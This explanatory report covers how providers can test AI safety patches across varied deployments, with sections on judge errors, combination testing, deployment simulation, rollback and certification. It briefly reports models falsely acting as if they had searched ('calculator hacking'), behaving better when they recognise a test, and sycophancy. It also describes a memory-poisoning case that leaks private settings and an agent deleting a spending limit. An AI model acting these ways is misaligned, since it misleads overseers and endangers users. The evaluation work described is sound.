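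Medical statisticians have the same problem when they look for unusually bad clinics. Nguyen, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Fixed Effects Profiling Models and Applications in End-Stage Kidney Disease Patients*, explain that sharing information among dialysis centers lowers the average error but greatly reduces the power to identify extreme centers. According to *Observed to expected or logistic regression to identify hospitals*, the usual solution is to test each hospital with a separate effect and then share information when estimating its rate. A provider can likewise search for harmed deployments in the separate results and use the hierarchical model to estimate effect sizes.

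Testing can also adapt as results come in. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a method that stops testing early on items with consistent results and uses the remaining runs where uncertainty is greatest. In the example, the deployment estimated at +0.4 points would be a good candidate for more runs.

### Errors by the judge

Language models grade most safety tests, and their mistakes can distort an effect or create a false one. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate the rate a judge reports to the true rate:

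reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe outputs that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe outputs that it flags by mistake. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a fall in the true rate of unsafe outputs from 5% to 1% is measured as a fall from 9.25% to 5.85%. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change. The false alarms cancel in this example, but the measured fall is 3.4 points instead of 4, which is 15% too small.

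A bigger problem arises if a patch changes how often the judge flags safe answers as unsafe. Suppose the patched model adds warnings to its answers, and the judge's FPR drops from 5% to 2%. In a deployment whose true unsafe rate stays at 5%, the measured rate would fall by almost 3 points. If the model adds the warnings in only some deployments, the patch would appear to have uneven effects even if it changed the true unsafe rate equally in all of them.

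Feng and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates from a small set of outputs that people have labeled, but the set can't be very small when failures are rare. With 200 safe outputs and an FPR of 5%, the margin of error on the FPR is about 3 percentage points, which is larger than the example fleet's 2% unsafe rate. Reducing that margin to half a point would take over 7,000 human labels, and more grades from the judge wouldn't reduce it. For a before-and-after comparison, the tester can use fewer labels to check whether the error rates stay the same across versions and types of deployment.

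Changing the judge between the two tests can be even worse. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had Claude models review about two dozen research papers. Moving from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 cut the share of accepted papers by 79 percentage points under one set of instructions and by 43 under another. This is also direct evidence that the same model update can have different effects under different instructions, although the new model accepted about one paper in eight under both.

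A judge model may change even when its version name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an eight-run experiment in June with the same dated version of GPT-4o and no longer found the strong effect it had found in May. The paper attributes this to an unannounced model update, but this is a single case. The safest approach is to save the outputs from both versions of the model being tested and have one judge grade them together, in random order.

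### Testing many deployments at once

If a provider tests 200 deployments at the usual 5% level and the patch does nothing, about ten will show a "significant" effect, half of them in the harmful direction. Holm's method reduces the risk of such false alarms by requiring stronger evidence. It sorts the results by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. The smallest must be below 0.05/200, the next below 0.05/199, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. *evalci* (2026) applies these corrections to every comparison the tester has made, including any the tester might prefer not to report.

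Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for workplace agents, specified in advance three main comparisons, to be corrected with Holm's method, and 60 secondary ones, to be corrected with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. After the researchers excluded four faulty items, one difference was 3.0 points, with an uncorrected 95% interval of 0.6 to 5.7, which excludes zero. After Holm's correction, its p-value was 0.08, so it no longer counted as significant.

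A strict correction makes real safety regressions easier to miss. Because a missed regression leaves a customer with a less safe product and a false alarm only requires another test, it is better to use a looser threshold and retest the flagged deployments. Suppose the patch harms 20 of 200 deployments, raising their unsafe rate from 5% to 11%, and has no effect on the others. A first round with 320 requests on each side would flag about 16 of the harmed deployments and four or five of the rest. Retesting those with 1,000 fresh requests on each side would rule out almost all the false alarms and confirm almost all the real regressions among them.

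### Average, worst group or worst case?

The provider also has to decide which number should determine whether to release a patch. In the example fleet, the answer depends on how much weight the worst-affected deployments get:

| Target | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|
| Average over all deployments | −3 points |
| Average over the worst-affected fifth | +1 point |
| Average over the worst-affected tenth | +6 points |

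The average is the right measure of total harm and the easiest to estimate, but gains for most customers can offset losses to a few. Abbas and colleagues argue that limits on severe failures should hold for each affected group as well as for the whole population, and for low-value requests as well as high-value ones.

A worst-group target requires the provider to define the groups beforehand, for example by type of fine-tune or length of memory. If the harmed deployments are scattered across those groups, every group can look fine.

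A worst-case target covers every deployment, but sampling can't verify it because the worst deployment may not be in the sample. The highest measured unsafe rate also overstates the true rate. If 200 deployments all have a true unsafe rate of 5% and each gets 100 requests, the highest measured rate will typically be about 12%. If a provider blocked every patch with such a result, it would never release any.

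The provider can set any of these targets for the final rate or for the change from before the patch. A limit on the final rate protects users, while a limit on the change shows whether the patch caused the problem. A model that does badly in some language after safety training may have been weak in it already, so *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares models before and after the training.

If the provider can identify the 10% of deployments that the patch makes less safe, it can leave them on the old version while it works on a different fix, and patch the other 90%. This avoids making some customers less safe to protect others. The fleet's unsafe rate would then be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%, which is lower than if every deployment had received the patch.

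## How can an update be tested across many different deployments?

To keep a patch away from the deployments it would harm, a provider has to find them first. It can't test thousands of deployments one by one, so it has to test some and predict how the rest will respond. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) explains that tests of the model alone can inform the evaluation of an agent but can't establish how every agent using the model will behave.

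### Recording and grouping deployments

The provider first needs a record of each deployment's configuration. For the pharmacy's assistant, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version name |
| Fine-tune | Adapter, rank 16, trained on pharmacy chats |
| System prompt | Version 14, with a fingerprint of the text |
| Memory | Running summaries, eight months old, written by two successive models |
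| Tools | Prescription lookup, read-only |
| Harness and platform | Version number, cloud provider |
| Settings | High effort |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the prompt. It changes whenever the text does, so the provider can tell, without reading the prompt, that the pharmacy has edited it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with industrial equipment, recommends keeping the model version fixed and logging it with every decision. Without the log, an operator may not be able to tell later which version made a mistake.

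The provider then groups deployments using only the features likely to change a patch's effect, such as the type of fine-tune, the memory design and the age of the notes. It can't make a group for every configuration. The 60 feature flags that OpenAI removed from Codex, for example, allowed more than a billion billion combinations.

Similar behavior before the patch is not enough to group deployments together. The three harmful fine-tunes in Li's experiment had similar safety rates before RESTA but responded to it very differently. To check a group, the provider can test the patch on several of its members and split the group if the effects differ by more than chance would explain.

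Sometimes an update fails only under a combination of features that nobody thought to test. This happened to Cloudflare, a company that filters and delivers internet traffic, on December 5, 2025, while it was protecting customers from a serious flaw in a popular web framework. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool, and the change reached the whole network within seconds. Websites failed only if they used both the company's older proxy software and its managed set of security rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. The faulty code was years old, but engineers had never used the kill switch on the type of rule involved.

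### Sixteen tests instead of 1,024

Suppose a provider describes its fleet with five factors, each with four values:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune | None, legal, medical, code |
| System prompt | None, short, long, role-play |
| Memory | None, one week, three months, one year |
| Tools | None, web search, payments, running code |
| Harness | Plain chat, or one of three agent programs |

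There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Combination testing uses a much smaller set of tests that still includes every pair of values. Three yes-or-no factors have eight combinations, for example, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Fine-tuned | Long memory | Can run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Every pair of columns contains all four combinations of yes and no. If a patch harms every fine-tuned deployment with a long memory, test 4 can reveal it. But if the harm also requires the ability to run code, none of the four tests can reveal it.

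Sloane's *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays* lists a 16-test design for five factors with four values each. The design covers every pair of values from different factors exactly once. Fewer than 16 tests could not cover them all, because any two factors have 16 pairs of values and each test covers only one of those. The five factors form ten pairs of factors, so there are 160 pairs of values in all, and each test covers ten.

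The case for testing pairs of factors comes from ordinary software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most failures and that combinations of three or more cause progressively fewer. In a web server studied by Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), single values caused roughly 40% of failures and pairs caused another 30%. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) cites research in which testing all pairs would have found 70% of faults and testing all triples 90%. Finding every fault in the systems studied required testing combinations of up to six factors.

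The 16 tests cover only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values. If a failure occurs only with one particular combination of three values, the tests have a three-in-four chance of missing it. For a combination of four, the chance is 15 in 16. Covering every combination of three takes 64 tests, and covering every combination of four takes 256.

Agents can easily have failures that occur only when three conditions are met. In Mao's example, a saved procedure leaks private settings only if the agent learned it from a malicious request, its memory search finds the procedure, and its tools can send data out. A tester who varies only two of these conditions at a time could wrongly conclude that the agent is safe.

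Combination testing also takes more runs with language models. A conventional program often fails every time the right conditions occur, so one run can be enough, but a patched model may fail in only a few percent of runs. The earlier example needed 320 requests before the patch and 320 after. At that rate, testing 16 configurations takes 10,240 runs, and testing all 1,024 would take about 655,000. When one of the 16 tests shows harm, the tester still has to find which of its ten pairs is responsible, usually by changing one factor at a time.

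Quantities such as memory length are also hard to test. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers have to reduce them to a few fixed values. A patch might pass tests with one week and three months of notes but fail with six weeks, for instance if the harness first compresses the notes at that point.

*TestifAI* (2026) notes that this approach assumes most failures involve only a few factors. There is little evidence on whether this holds for AI agents. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on Llama-3.1-8B. The components were planning instructions, tools, working memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection (prompting the model to evaluate its own work). On questions that require several facts, adding up the components' separate effects explained 92% of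 the variation in average scores. It also predicted combinations left out of the fitting better than a formula that included interactions between pairs of components.

This suggests that a provider can learn a lot about the rest of a fleet from a few tests. But tools alone had by far the largest effect, so the formula could fit well and still miss smaller interactions. Adding self-reflection to an agent with tools lowered its average score over ten runs from 0.233 to 0.193, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the agent also had structured reasoning, adding self-reflection raised the score from 0.215 to 0.220. Liu measured answer quality, not safety, and a component that slightly lowers quality in one setup may affect unsafe behavior quite differently.

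### Replaying real conversations

Combination testing determines which configurations to test, but the tester still has to choose the requests. In conventional software, engineers can often trace which tests a code change could affect. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that a change to an AI agent doesn't directly show which tests it could affect. One solution is to take requests from real use, in the hope that they reveal problems nobody thought of.

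Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their method, called Deployment Simulation, works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
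3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have a grading model count unwanted behaviors in these replies, such as hateful content or false claims about using a tool.

The rate of each behavior in the simulation is used to forecast its rate after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers grade its real replies in the same way and compare the two rates. They studied the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had improved the simulation after the model's release.

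The team compared the method with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing test, which used difficult prompts that had drawn bad answers from earlier models. The other assumed that each behavior would be as common as in the previous model.

| Comparison | Deployment Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, large changes (13 cases) | 12 | Difficult prompts: 7 |
| Right direction, all changes (27 cases) | 20 | Difficult prompts: 16 |
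| Closer estimate, GPT-5.4, large changes (11 behaviors) | 8 | No change: 3 |
| Closer estimate, GPT-5.4, small changes (9 behaviors) | 3 | No change: 6 |

For large changes, meaning those by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Five cases account for the whole difference. Three of them concern extremism, where no model had failed any of the difficult prompts, so those prompts predicted no change.

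Across all 20 behaviors, Deployment Simulation was no better overall than assuming no change. It gave the closer estimate for 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). It did well on behaviors that changed a lot, but the researchers identified those behaviors after seeing the real rates, so it is hard to know in advance when to rely on the method.

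According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, 21 times the 1.7 that the simulation predicted. The earlier GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better estimate.

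Another advantage of replay over invented tests is that models rarely recognize it as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish evaluations from real use, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. It labeled conventional tests as evaluations at least 98.9% of the time. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it does with customers, so a patch's effect in the test could also differ from its effect in real use.

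### When the test environment doesn't match

To find the source of the errors, the researchers ran another simulation of GPT-5.4, this time with conversations from its own release. If r stands for the rate of a behavior, the forecast's error is the product of two ratios:

forecast r / real r = (forecast r / r with GPT-5.4's own conversations) × (r with GPT-5.4's own conversations / real r)

The first ratio measures the effect of using older conversations for the forecast. The second compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, so it measures how far the test environment differs from the real one. This mismatch caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so it must account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking.

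Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the test generated replies with different software from the real product, which they have since fixed. But OpenAI was simulating its own product, with full access to its own systems. It would know far less about a customer's harness, tools and stored notes, so a test on its own servers could differ even more from what that customer's users see.

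The study also left out many of the deployments that are likely to differ most. Its main analysis excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from developers' own products through the API, and the coding agent Codex. It left out staff, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Its forecasts are averages over the remaining ChatGPT traffic, so they can be accurate for the average user and still miss a regression in a hospital's fine-tuned model.

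OpenAI could break down the forecasts by type of user, but rare behaviors would become hard to measure. The GPT-5.4 sample contained about 700,000 conversations. A group that made up 1% of the sample would have about 7,000 conversations, with only two or three expected cases of calculator hacking at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. Even with the full data, OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

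A separate experiment covers part of the gap. The researchers used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, so another model simulated the tools' responses. That second model was given a record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services.

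GPT-5.4 then tried to tell the simulated runs from real ones. With this extra information, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without it; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. However, GPT-5.4 also produced the simulated responses, so it may have overlooked some of its own mistakes. Simulating GPT-5.4's own use gave rates of bad behavior close to the real ones, which is better evidence that the simulations are realistic. All of this evidence comes from one company's employees, and only from tasks for which the researchers had the complete code.

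The team also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 that outside auditors could use. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44, but the estimates are still useful for ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found much larger errors, by a factor of about 37, for the behaviors most closely connected to agents' work. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, so these conversations provide little evidence about agents with months of notes.

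### Replay on a copy of the agent

To test an agent with a long history, the provider or customer can copy its notes, settings and recorded tool results. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to replay past investigations with a new model. The new model gets the same tool results as the old one, and the software compares the two models' observations, inferences and final verdicts. The replay makes no live calls, so the new model can't damage anything.

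Replaying a recording works as long as the new model looks up the same information. If the invoice agent used to look up a supplier's address and now looks up the supplier's bank details, the recording won't contain the result. The tester then has to simulate one, as OpenAI did, or provide a safe copy of the database.

To test a software change, *Chronicle* (2026) runs the new code at selected steps and takes everything else from a recording of an earlier run. On six recorded failures, a full replay gave identical results in all 20 repetitions. This consistency makes it easier to check whether a repair to the harness works. But if the model's replies come from the recording, the test can't measure the effect of a change to the model's weights. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) has the same limit when it uses made-up model replies to make its tests reproducible.

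The tester needs to run the new model on both a read-only and an editable copy of the memory. The read-only copy, like the snapshots in Al-Tawaha's experiments, shows how the model uses the notes it inherits, and the editable copy shows how the model changes them. For the invoice agent, the tester could give the model an editable copy, replay three months of invoices in a few hours with a dummy payment service, and then check whether the £500 limit is still in the notes. The old model should process the same invoices on its own copy, because it might lose the limit too.

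Replaying recorded requests doesn't show how people would react to the new model, though. If the model makes a mistake on the tenth invoice, the real owner might correct it, but the recorded requests stay the same. Replay can therefore make a problem look worse than it would be in real use, or miss problems that arise when people change their behavior in response to the model.

### Tests run by the customer

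A hospital or law firm may not be allowed to give its data to the provider, but it can run the tests itself. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of test cases covering the customer's main tasks and earlier failures. The customer runs the set automatically whenever the model version, the prompts, the document search or a large part of the document collection changes, then accepts the change or rolls it back.

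The tests should ignore harmless changes in wording, such as the pharmacy's assistant replacing "please ask a pharmacist" with "your pharmacist can advise you". The framework checks for new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of private data. The tutorial on industrial equipment similarly evaluates an update by whether the agent's proposed action is valid.

A customer can test an update without showing the provider any conversations. It could run 500 requests through the model before and after the update and report only four numbers: how many answers were safe both times, unsafe both times, safe only after the update, and unsafe only after the update. The provider can use these counts to calculate the update's effect and the regression rate, and combine the results with those of similar customers.

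Customers' results are hard to compare if each customer uses its own requests and its own judge, so the provider could ask all of them to include a common set of cases alongside their private ones. The provider also has to keep the old version available while customers test the new one. Small businesses may not have the staff to run tests, so results from volunteers will mostly describe larger and better-organized customers.

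### Releasing the update in stages

*Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes how Uber, the ride-hailing company, releases new models on a platform that had more than 400 active uses of machine learning in 2025. Engineers first test a new model on historical data. They then use shadow testing, in which the new model processes copies of live requests while users see only the old model's output. More than 75% of critical online uses had this step. Next, the new model receives a small share of real traffic, and the system automatically returns to the old version if errors, delays or processor use exceed set limits.

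Uber's process works well for models that make a single prediction, such as an arrival time. Agents are harder to shadow because the new agent must not send a second payment or email. Uber says it is still extending its system to monitor agents' policy compliance and false statements.

Before its outage in December 2025, Cloudflare released software gradually, but the setting that caused the failure went through a separate system that did not release changes in stages. Cloudflare has since built a tool called Snapstone, which it says gives configuration changes gradual release, live monitoring and automatic rollback by default. AI providers need the same safeguards for system prompts and filters, because a single new line in a prompt can change the behavior of every deployment that uses it.

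The first deployments to get an update are often unusual. They may belong to the provider's staff, to customers who volunteer, or to people who install every release immediately. These customers may have newer software and shorter histories than the rest. Anthropic's internal tests of Claude Code missed the caching bug partly because not all of its staff used the public version.

Suppose a patch harms the 10% of deployments in a fleet that have old, heavily edited notes. A random sample of 100 deployments would include about ten of these, and almost certainly at least one. But if only 1% of volunteers have such notes, a trial with 100 volunteers has a 37% chance of including none. A larger trial with the same kind of volunteers would help, but choosing some deployments from every group is more efficient.

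A short trial can also end before the harm begins. Suppose agents rewrite their notes every 30 days, on different dates. In a three-day trial, only about a tenth of them will rewrite their notes with the new model. If the harm appears only after the third rewrite, cases will start about two to three months after the update, depending on the agent.

OpenAI had a related problem with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025. The company says its offline evaluations and A/B tests with users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Users may like an agreeable answer today even if months of such answers would harm them.

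Some failures take time to appear, so the provider has to keep testing after every deployment has received the update. It could keep unpatched copies of some agents as a control group and replay the same requests on both versions each month. This would avoid leaving customers on a less safe version.

### When to roll back

The provider should decide what would trigger a rollback before the release, when there is less pressure to explain bad results away. Different problems need different triggers:

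| Problem | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault | Failed requests or long delays | Automatic rollback within minutes |
| Serious unsafe action, such as a payment without approval | One confirmed case | Pause the rollout and investigate |
| More unsafe answers in one group | Paired tests on that group | Return the group to the old version |
| Gradual damage to notes | Monthly checks for key facts and rules | Restore a saved copy and keep valid later changes |

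Automatic systems are best at catching problems that cause errors or delays. Cloudflare's alarms led it to declare an incident within three minutes, and engineers had restored all traffic 25 minutes after the change. But an assistant can recommend a dangerous dose of sleeping tablets without producing an error message or a delay, and the limits in Uber's automatic rollback would not catch that.

A trigger based on unsafe answers has to allow for chance, especially if the software checks it every hour, because even a harmless update will eventually be followed by an hour with unusually many unsafe answers. An earlier monitoring system at Uber had a false alarm rate of just over 30% because it treated sessions from the same user as independent. A corrected method reduced the rate to 5%. An AI provider could easily make the same mistake by treating 1,000 conversations from one pharmacy's deployment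 as if they came from 1,000 different deployments.

Rolling back a safety patch also brings back the problem it was meant to fix. If attackers are already exploiting that problem, the provider may do better to block the dangerous requests with an outside filter while it repairs the patch, even if that means refusing some harmless requests for a few days.

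## What can a certificate for an update guarantee?

The owner of the online pharmacy did not help test the provider's latest patch and wants to know whether it is safe for her assistant. The provider could give her a certificate, a signed statement that something meets set requirements. How much she can learn from it depends on whether the provider has certified the patch, her patched deployment, or its process for making and releasing patches.

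### Patch, deployment or process

Certifying the patch takes the least work, because one set of tests produces one document for every customer. A fingerprint of the file shows that each customer received the same patch. However, the patch's effect also depends on the deployment. In Li's experiment, the RESTA patch raised the rate of safe answers by 81 points in one fine-tuned model and lowered it by 3 in another. A certificate for the patch file alone would have been equally valid for both.

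Certifying each deployment answers her question more directly, because the tester uses the owner's fine-tune, system prompt and assistant's notes. But showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 in each of 200 deployments takes about 6 million runs. The result can also go out of date within days. The invoice agent would have passed a test on Monday, but by Wednesday it had deleted its £500 limit. If a deployment trains its own weights, the tested version may exist only briefly.

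To certify a provider's update process, an auditor checks whether the provider records configurations, tests each patch on a suitable sample and can undo a bad release. This certificate can stay valid through many patches, but a provider with a careful process can still release a harmful update. Anthropic's caching bug in Claude Code, for example, passed human and automated review and several kinds of tests.

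Regulators of medical devices and vehicles already have rules for software that changes after sale, and these rules combine the three approaches.

### Medical devices: approval before the change exists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device describe future changes when it applies to sell the device. If the agency accepts this "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress authorized these plans in December 2022.

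FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain. The FDA's 2025 version, issued that August, replaced it and keeps the same three parts:

- a description of each planned change;
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing it, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

Under the 2024 text, manufacturers should specify whether they will make the same change on all devices or adapt it to particular hospitals or patients. For a local change, the plan should describe the local conditions that justify it. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the current version still covers both types of change.

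FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar by agency staff, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The approved plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software for speed, as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that processes images 20% faster and is just as accurate needs no new application. The manufacturer has to apply again to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't mention that change.

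The FDA also says that the manufacturer should compare each modified version with the original, then assess how one change affects another and what all of them do together. A model provider could apply this to a customer's fine-tune and a safety patch by testing each alone and both together. The FDA also advises that test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. Similarly, a model provider would benefit from testing a patch on fine-tunes that it did not use to develop the patch.

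The plan works because one manufacturer controls the changes. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A model provider, however, doesn't know what its customers will add to their system prompts. The provider could plan its own patches this way, but each customer would need a separate plan for its part of the system.

### Vehicles: checking the configuration first

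UN Regulation No. 156 (2021) sets the rules for vehicle software updates. Before sending out an update, a manufacturer must identify the target vehicles and confirm that the update is compatible with their last known hardware and software. It must keep a list of those vehicles and a record of the check. It must also identify other systems that depend on the updated one, and consider whether earlier test results still apply after the change.

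An authority audits the manufacturer's update process and issues a certificate for it, valid for at most three years. The authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate. It also approves each type of vehicle separately, after testing a vehicle of that type. If the process certificate expires, existing vehicle approvals remain valid.

According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, the regulation has applied to new types of mass-produced cars, trucks and trailers in the EU since July 7, 2024. Since July 7, 2026, it has also applied to every new complete vehicle whose manufacturer sends updates that affect approved characteristics. From July 7, 2029, it will also apply to vehicles that one company starts and another completes. The UN has amended the regulation since 2021, and further changes are under discussion.

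Some of those discussions concern a problem that could also affect AI certificates. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a German proposal from March 2026. The proposal followed a case in which one authority certified the update process and another approved the vehicle. Germany reported that this caused problems with assessment and enforcement, and proposed that a single authority certify the process and approve the vehicle. A paper from the UK warned of "huge consequences" for manufacturers that use several authorities.

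### The EU AI Act: planned and unplanned changes

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. A provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". As adopted, the Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This exemption is close to the FDA's approach.

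Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

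Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as a provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarizes the rule that later changes by the original provider, including fine-tuning, never create a new model. A safety patch from that provider is therefore part of the same model's lifecycle.

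A customer that fine-tunes the model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the fine-tuning must use more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the customer can't find out or estimate the original amount, it uses a fixed threshold. The law firm Freshfields gives this threshold as one-third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risks, the Act's category for the most capable models.

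Few customers will come near the threshold. Suppose a provider used 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters, and a customer fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, so the fine-tuning takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

The customer could do over 500,000 times as much training and still be below the threshold.

Whether a certificate for a patch is still valid should depend on tests of the fine-tuned model's behavior, not on the amount of fine-tuning. In Li et al.'s experiments, fine-tuning on only 500 harmful examples made RESTA nearly useless. The amount of fine-tuning may still be a sensible way to decide who has to file documents about a model.

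### What carries over to AI agents

Checking the configuration before an update, as vehicle manufacturers do, would work well for AI deployments too. A provider that records each deployment's configuration could withhold a patch from any deployment that has changed since the last check. The UN also requires manufacturers to keep a list of the vehicles each update targets. A similar list of users would have helped investigators of the Claude Code faults, who had to work out which users had received which change.

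Memory is much harder to describe. A manufacturer can list the parts and software versions in a car, and they stay the same until someone changes them. If an agent has written 300 notes and may keep or delete each one, it could have about 10⁹⁰ different memories. The provider could fingerprint the current notes, but the next conversation might change them and invalidate the certificate.

The certificate can set conditions that software can check, such as the memory design, the age of the oldest note and whether certain rules are still present. Two agents can meet the same conditions and still behave differently. In Guo's experiments, for example, a history of conversations about one theme made GPT-4o more likely to comply with harmful requests related to that theme. The certificate can therefore state how a group of agents is expected to behave, with a margin for exceptions, but it can't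 guarantee how an agent will behave with every possible memory.

Testing a single example also works poorly for fine-tuned models. An authority can test one car of a type because the manufacturer builds the others to the same design, but two fine-tunes of one model may have little in common apart from their base.

The UN's rollback rule for vehicles would also leave a gap if applied to AI models. It requires that a vehicle be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops partway. A model update can install correctly but damage an agent's notes over the following month, and restoring the old weights won't repair them.

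### A sample certificate

The model certificate in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) has spaces for the manufacturer, the dates of the checks, the report number and an expiry date. It doesn't describe how any vehicle behaves. For an AI patch, customers would need more detail. A certificate for a patch that reduces unsafe advice about medicines might look like this:

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
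| Update | Safety patch 7 for one named model version, with the file's fingerprint |
| Configurations covered | Adapters up to rank 16, trained on customer-service chats with the provider's method; running-summary memory with notes up to 12 months old; read-only tools; two named harness versions; high effort |
| Behaviors tested | Unsafe advice about doses; refusals of harmless health questions |
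| Pass mark | At most 10 unsafe answers to 1,000 risky requests, and at most 30 refusals of 1,000 harmless ones |
| Result | The tester drew 59 deployments at random from the 1,200 covered, and all passed |
| Error bound | With 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of the covered deployments would fail this test |
| Exclusions | Languages other than English; tools that place orders or change records; deployments that train their own weights |
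| Monitoring | Each month, the customer sends 200 risky requests to a copy of the deployment; seven or more unsafe answers require a full retest |
| Expiry | After six months, or when the oldest note is 12 months old, whichever comes first |
| Events that void it | A new model version, a retrained adapter, a new tool, a new memory design, or removal of the instruction to refer dosage questions to a pharmacist |

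The pharmacy's assistant is within the certificate's limits. It has running summaries, a read-only prescription lookup and a rank-16 adapter trained on pharmacy chats. Its oldest notes are eight months old, so its certificate will expire in four months, when those notes will be a year old.

The owner can conclude only that the patch has probably left her assistant acceptably safe. Just under 5% of the covered deployments, or nearly 60, could still fail the test, and hers could be one of them. To show that fewer than 1% would fail, the provider would have to test 299 deployments without a failure.

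She could also run the full test on her own deployment. If ten of its answers to the 1,000 risky requests were unsafe, she could be 95% confident that its true rate of unsafe answers to such requests was below about 1.7%. That calculation allows for chance but not for mistakes by the judge, so the certificate should name the judge and give its error rates.

The pass mark limits only the rate of unsafe answers after the patch, so a deployment could pass even if the patch made it worse. For example, a deployment whose rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5% would probably pass. The provider should publish the results from before the patch with the certificate.

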